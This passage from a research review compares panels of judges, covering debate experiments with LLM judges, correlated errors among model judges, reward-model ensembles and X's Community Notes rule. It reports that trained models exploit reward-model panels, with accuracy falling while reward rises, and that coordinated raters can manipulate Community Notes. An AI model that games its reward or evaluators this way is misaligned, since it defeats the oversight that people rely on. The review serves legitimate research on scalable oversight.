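Carro and colleagues had to create the mistaken beliefs in their model judges, because the models could already answer most of the questions correctly. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, was right 85 per cent of the time before reading anything. The researchers instructed each judge to hold either the true or the false general belief, and built panels of three or seven judges in which one side had a majority of one.

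Uniform panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Judges on mixed panels were drawn at random from five OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, and each had a persona with a religion, gender, political affiliation and other traits. The table shows how often individual judges were right.

| Panel | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
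| Seven copies | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Three mixed | 59.9% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Seven mixed | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

Discussion clearly helped only the mixed panels of seven, raising their accuracy by 6.0 points (p = 0.006). Seven judges were not reliably more accurate than three under any protocol, whether they talked or voted. In the panels of copies, the majority vote mostly matched the belief the researchers had given most of the judges. Panels of three were right 95 per cent of the time when the majority was informed and 12 per cent when it was mistaken. For panels of seven, the figures were 92 and 21 per cent.

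The averages for the copies were flat because debate moved informed and mistaken copies in opposite directions. In panels of three, it raised the accuracy of informed copies from 91 to 97 per cent and lowered that of mistaken copies from 11 to 4 per cent. These were copies of one model reading the same transcripts, but their instructions gave them different beliefs. Among people who judged alone, debate made both groups more accurate, raising informed judges from 62 to 70 per cent and mistaken judges from 20 to 44 per cent.

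Discussion then brought the copies' answers closer together again, mostly because judges in the minority gave in. In panels of three, 25 per cent of minority judges changed their answer, compared with 8 per cent of majority judges. When the researchers required a consensus, 54 per cent of minority judges changed their answer, and the panel's accuracy fell from 49 to 44 per cent. In panels of three, 26 per cent of minority copies with the right answer abandoned it, while 18 per cent of those with the wrong answer corrected it. In mixed panels of seven, only 11 per cent of correct minority judges gave in, and 28 per cent of mistaken ones switched to the right answer.

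This could mean that different models detect different flaws in an argument. But as Carro and colleagues point out, model and persona varied together, so the benefit can't be attributed to either. The mixed panels were also more accurate from the start, partly because the false beliefs were instilled least successfully in them. A judge that never fully adopted a false belief is easier to talk out of it. The researchers did not test voting in mixed panels, which would have shown how much the judges' errors differed before the judges influenced one another.

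They give other reasons for calling the panel results preliminary. The model judges had instructions to keep to an assigned belief but revise it if the debate gave strong reasons, and some may have treated these instructions as conflicting. No expert checked the 100 pairs of statements. The debaters argued for statements they had been given, so neither the human nor the model results show how a panel would fare against a system that searched for the false claim the panel was most likely to accept.

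### How often model judges make the same mistakes

Three other studies from 2026 compared model judges' errors directly. The highest correlations came from asking one model several times. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had models choose the better of two answers, with some randomness so that repeated verdicts could differ. On deliberately tricky comparisons, the errors in a model's repeated verdicts had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. At a correlation of 0.95, five verdicts carry as much information as 1.04 independent ones. Accordingly, the smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3 per cent of the time with one vote and 48.2 per cent with five.

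Different models share far fewer errors than copies of the same model do, but they still share many. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. The average error correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with an expected number below one if their errors had been independent. The majority answer was right on 72.0 per cent of pairs, and the best single model on 71.8 per cent. A majority of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94 per cent.

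Choosing judges from different developers barely helped. The average correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different ones. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best model from each developer, the remaining seven were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, because the strongest models tended to fail on the same hard pairs. In about half the cases where all nine models were wrong, they had reported a contradiction that wasn't there. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

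Even a different type of model can make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared ordinary language models with Jev, a commercial system that gives probabilities for a fixed list of answers and writes no text. They examined how three language models had judged 84 cases in which Jev was wrong but especially confident. The language models had given the same wrong answer in 96 per cent of these verdicts, compared with about 50 per cent if the errors had been independent. For a second system of Jev's type, the figures were 86 and 48 per cent. Pooling the judges' votes did not reliably beat the most accurate single judge.

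Some of these errors may be matters of opinion, since the human raters had disagreed with each other on most of Jev's confident mistakes. But the models also repeated Jev's answer when the raters were unanimous. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest several possible causes, including similar training, a reluctance to give top marks, and unwritten conventions known only to the human raters, but their data aren't enough to distinguish between them. If unwritten conventions are the cause, better instructions might help more than a new judge. Yang and colleagues also found that panels of different models fell short of what would be expected from independent judges when all the judges received the same prompt.

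Wrong labels in the answer key can make judges' errors look more alike than they are, because every judge who gives the right answer is counted as mistaken. Kohli partly checked for this by examining the 179 pairs on which at least 80 per cent of the human annotators agreed. On those pairs, the nine models were equivalent to 2.7 independent judges, so doubtful labels explain only a little of the overlap in errors.

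### What the model results imply for people

None of these correlations can be assumed to hold for human judges, because two language models may have learned from nearly the same text and in nearly the same way, while two people have not. Kohli made a rough comparison by drawing ten human labels at random for each pair of sentences. The ten labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the collection. By the formula for the effective number of judges, that implies an error correlation of 0.08 to 0.16 between two people, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 between two models.

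The comparison favors people because the human majority also decides which answers count as right. If most people share a misconception, the method marks it as correct and the few who avoid it as wrong. The method also draws each label from the whole crowd, so it can't detect whether two particular people with similar schooling or politics tend to be wrong on the same questions. The programming experiment by Wen and colleagues had an objective standard, and the evaluators' verdicts still correlated at about 0.5 after allowing for correctness. The errors of people with similar training and little time can therefore overlap as much as those of different models.

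Judges' disagreement can't settle how much error they share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove this for numerical scores. Suppose judge *j* gives an answer the score

$$r_j = q + c + u_j$$

where *q* is the answer's true quality, *c* is an error common to all the judges and *u* is the judge's own error. Averaging over *J* judges leaves an error with variance

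$$\text{Var}(c) + \frac{\text{Var}(u)}{J}$$

while the judges' scores spread around their average with an expected variance of

$$\frac{J-1}{J}\,\text{Var}(u)$$

The common error *c* appears in the first expression but not in the second, so making *c* three times as variable would not change how much the judges disagree.

Solving this problem requires comparing the scores with an outside standard, because an answer that is half a point better than it seems and one that every judge overrates by half a point can receive identical scores. If the standard is noisy, its noise looks like error that the judges share. Afrin and Shihab show that using two standards with unrelated errors, such as an exact checking program and a judge from outside the panel, can cancel out this noise.

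### Panels of reward models in training

Researchers had tried panels as a defence during training well before these measurements. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used several reward models instead of one, either to train a language model or to choose among its outputs. They did this because a system that learned to score higher with one reward model did not necessarily score higher with another, even though both had learned from the same data.

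Combining reward models into a panel reduced this problem. Developers usually train a reward model first on general text (pretraining) and then on human preferences (fine-tuning). Panels whose models were pretrained separately did better than panels whose models shared their pretraining and differed only in the random choices made during fine-tuning, and both kinds did better than a single reward model. But Eisenstein and colleagues also found several ways of exploiting the reward that still worked against panels, because all the models in the panel made similar errors.

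*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains both results. The average of many reward models approaches the true reward only if their errors are unbiased, and models fine-tuned from one base model may all err in the same direction.

Combining models from different developers doesn't remove the danger. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a small language model learned to solve school mathematics problems, and its reward was the average approval of four models, each from a different developer. The reward fluctuated less than with one evaluator. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising. One of the four evaluators was the model in training, which may have made the panel easier to exploit. The other three did not change during training, but including them did not prevent the decline in accuracy.

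### A rule that requires agreement between opponents

The panels so far count or average verdicts regardless of who gave them. Community Notes, on X, takes account of which raters agree. Contributors write short notes that correct a misleading post or add context, and other contributors rate how helpful each note is. Until March 2022, a majority of ratings decided whether everyone could see a note. The company, then called Twitter, replaced this with a rule that requires support from people with different points of view. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) report in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* that the change made the process less polarised. A banner had told raters about the new rule, so some may also have changed how they voted.

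*Two Fault Lines* (2026) sets out the model that X uses to predict the rating that user *u* gives to note *n*:

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

This is close to the rating model for arguments. The overall mean is μ, the rater intercept *i*ᵤ is leniency, and the note intercept *i*ₙ corresponds to argument strength. The last term takes the place of the interaction γ. Every rater and every note has a position on a single line (*f*), and the term raises the predicted rating when the two are on the same side of the middle and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The program estimates these positions from the pattern of ratings, without asking anyone about their politics.

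The note intercept is the part of a note's appeal that leniency and viewpoint don't explain, so X uses it to decide what to publish. An invented example shows why this differs from an average. Suppose the overall mean is 0.2, all raters are equally lenient, and each rater's viewpoint is either −1 or +1 on the line.

| | Raters at −1 | Raters at +1 | Average if 80% are at −1 | Note intercept | Note position |
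|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| Note B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0 |

Note A has the higher average because most raters are on its side. But its intercept is lower, and would stay at 0.3 even if 99 per cent of raters were at −1. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) gives the main conditions for publication as an intercept of at least 0.40 and a position between −0.5 and 0.5. Under these conditions, X would publish only Note B.

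The real program is stricter. When it fits the model, it penalises large intercepts five times as heavily as large positions, so when either could explain a note's support, it tends to credit viewpoint. The penalty also makes new notes wait. If *k* people have rated a note, and their ratings exceed what leniency and viewpoint predict by an average of *r̄*, then

$$i_n = \bar{r} \times \frac{k}{k + 8.97}$$

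This has the same effect as adding about nine ratings of zero to every note. A note with an *r̄* of 0.6 needs 18 actual ratings to reach 0.40, and one with an *r̄* of 0.45 needs 72.

### What the rule lets through

Evidence on the accuracy of notes is favourable but covers only some subjects. Laprevotte cites research in which medical professionals judged 98 per cent of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate, and other studies in which notes cut reshares of misleading posts by 45 to 62 per cent. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of how such notes depend on professional fact-checkers, also concludes that notes rated helpful tend to be accurate in at least some domains. These findings don't show that the agreement rule makes notes accurate, since most proposed notes might have been accurate anyway. *Community Notes* also points out that the rule can't make up for missing notes, such as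 when nobody writes one that both sides accept for a misleading post.

Requiring agreement across groups greatly reduces how many notes are published and how quickly. X publishes about 9 per cent of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post, by which time most people who will see the post have already done so. Meta, which adopted a similar system in 2025, published 6 per cent. According to Laprevotte, Meta concluded that the system was too slow and too easy to manipulate to extend to more countries.

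Disagreement between the two sides explains only part of this. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that met every other main condition but had too low an intercept. About a third of these notes had good enough ratings, but too few of them. Among the older notes in this third, 44 per cent received no further ratings from established contributors after the first day.

Laprevotte therefore tested a rule based on precedent. It publishes a note if the note has enough raters on each side of the line and if, on each side, it has at least as much support as several notes that X published earlier, and no more opposition. In a replay of 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026, the rule would have published three quarters of the notes that X published, a median of 0.9 hours sooner. It would also have published 35,945 others, which raters liked about as much as the notes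 that only X's rule accepted. Some of the lost coverage therefore seems avoidable while still requiring support from both sides. But the test judged notes only by their ratings, so it doesn't show whether they were true.

Manipulation is a more serious objection. In simulations that Laprevotte cites, a coordinated minority of 5 to 20 per cent of raters could keep helpful notes of their choice from appearing. Blocking is easy because a note needs support from both sides, so an organised group only has to withhold support from one. Other work shows that accounts can also get a note to appear. They first rate in a way that places them on one side, then support a note from the other side, which the program counts as agreement between opponents.

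Placing raters on a single line is a weakness even when everyone rates honestly. According to *Two Fault Lines*, X uses one dimension to avoid mistaking noise for patterns, and expects to add more as its data grow. Until then, the model treats two raters as opponents if they differ on that dimension, whatever else they have in common. Suppose a false note about a vaccine appealed to people who distrust doctors, and such people were equally common on both sides of the line. The model could not treat their support as partisan, and would attribute it to the note's intercept.

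### Which differences between judges help

Copies of one model share much more error than different models do, judging by correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 in one study and about 0.4 in another, although the two studies used different tasks. Using models from several developers instead of one reduces shared error only a little further. Separate pretraining helped reward models, and a mixture of models and personas made discussion more useful, but neither removed the shared errors. No study has yet compared a varied panel of people with a uniform one while measuring how often the members were wrong together.

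The best candidate for people is a difference in belief that bears on the question, as in Community Notes. The results for people who judged alone in Carro and colleagues' experiment give an idea of what such a rule could do for debate. After the debate, 70.2 per cent of informed judges and 44.4 per cent of mistaken judges were right. Suppose that two judges read each debate, that a verdict counts only if they agree, and that their errors are otherwise unrelated:

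| The two judges | They agree | Right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| Both informed | 58% | 85% |
| One of each | 48% | 65% |
| Both mistaken | 51% | 39% |

Someone supervising an AI system would not know which judges were informed, but could see that two judges held opposite beliefs and so choose a pair from the middle row. If the population is evenly divided, this achieves almost nothing, because random pairs that agree would be right 64 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for opposed pairs that agree. If 80 per cent of people hold the false belief, the figure for random pairs falls to 49 per cent, while the figure for opposed pairs stays at 65 per cent. Requiring agreement between opponents thus protects a verdict from the chance that most of the recruited judges share a false belief, just as it kept the 80 per cent majority from deciding the outcome for Note A.

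However, the pair reaches no verdict in just over half the cases. The judges would also have to state their beliefs again for each topic, since someone well informed about nuclear fusion may be mistaken about black holes. X can estimate a rater's position from many past ratings, but a debate judge with only a few past verdicts has to be asked for theirs.
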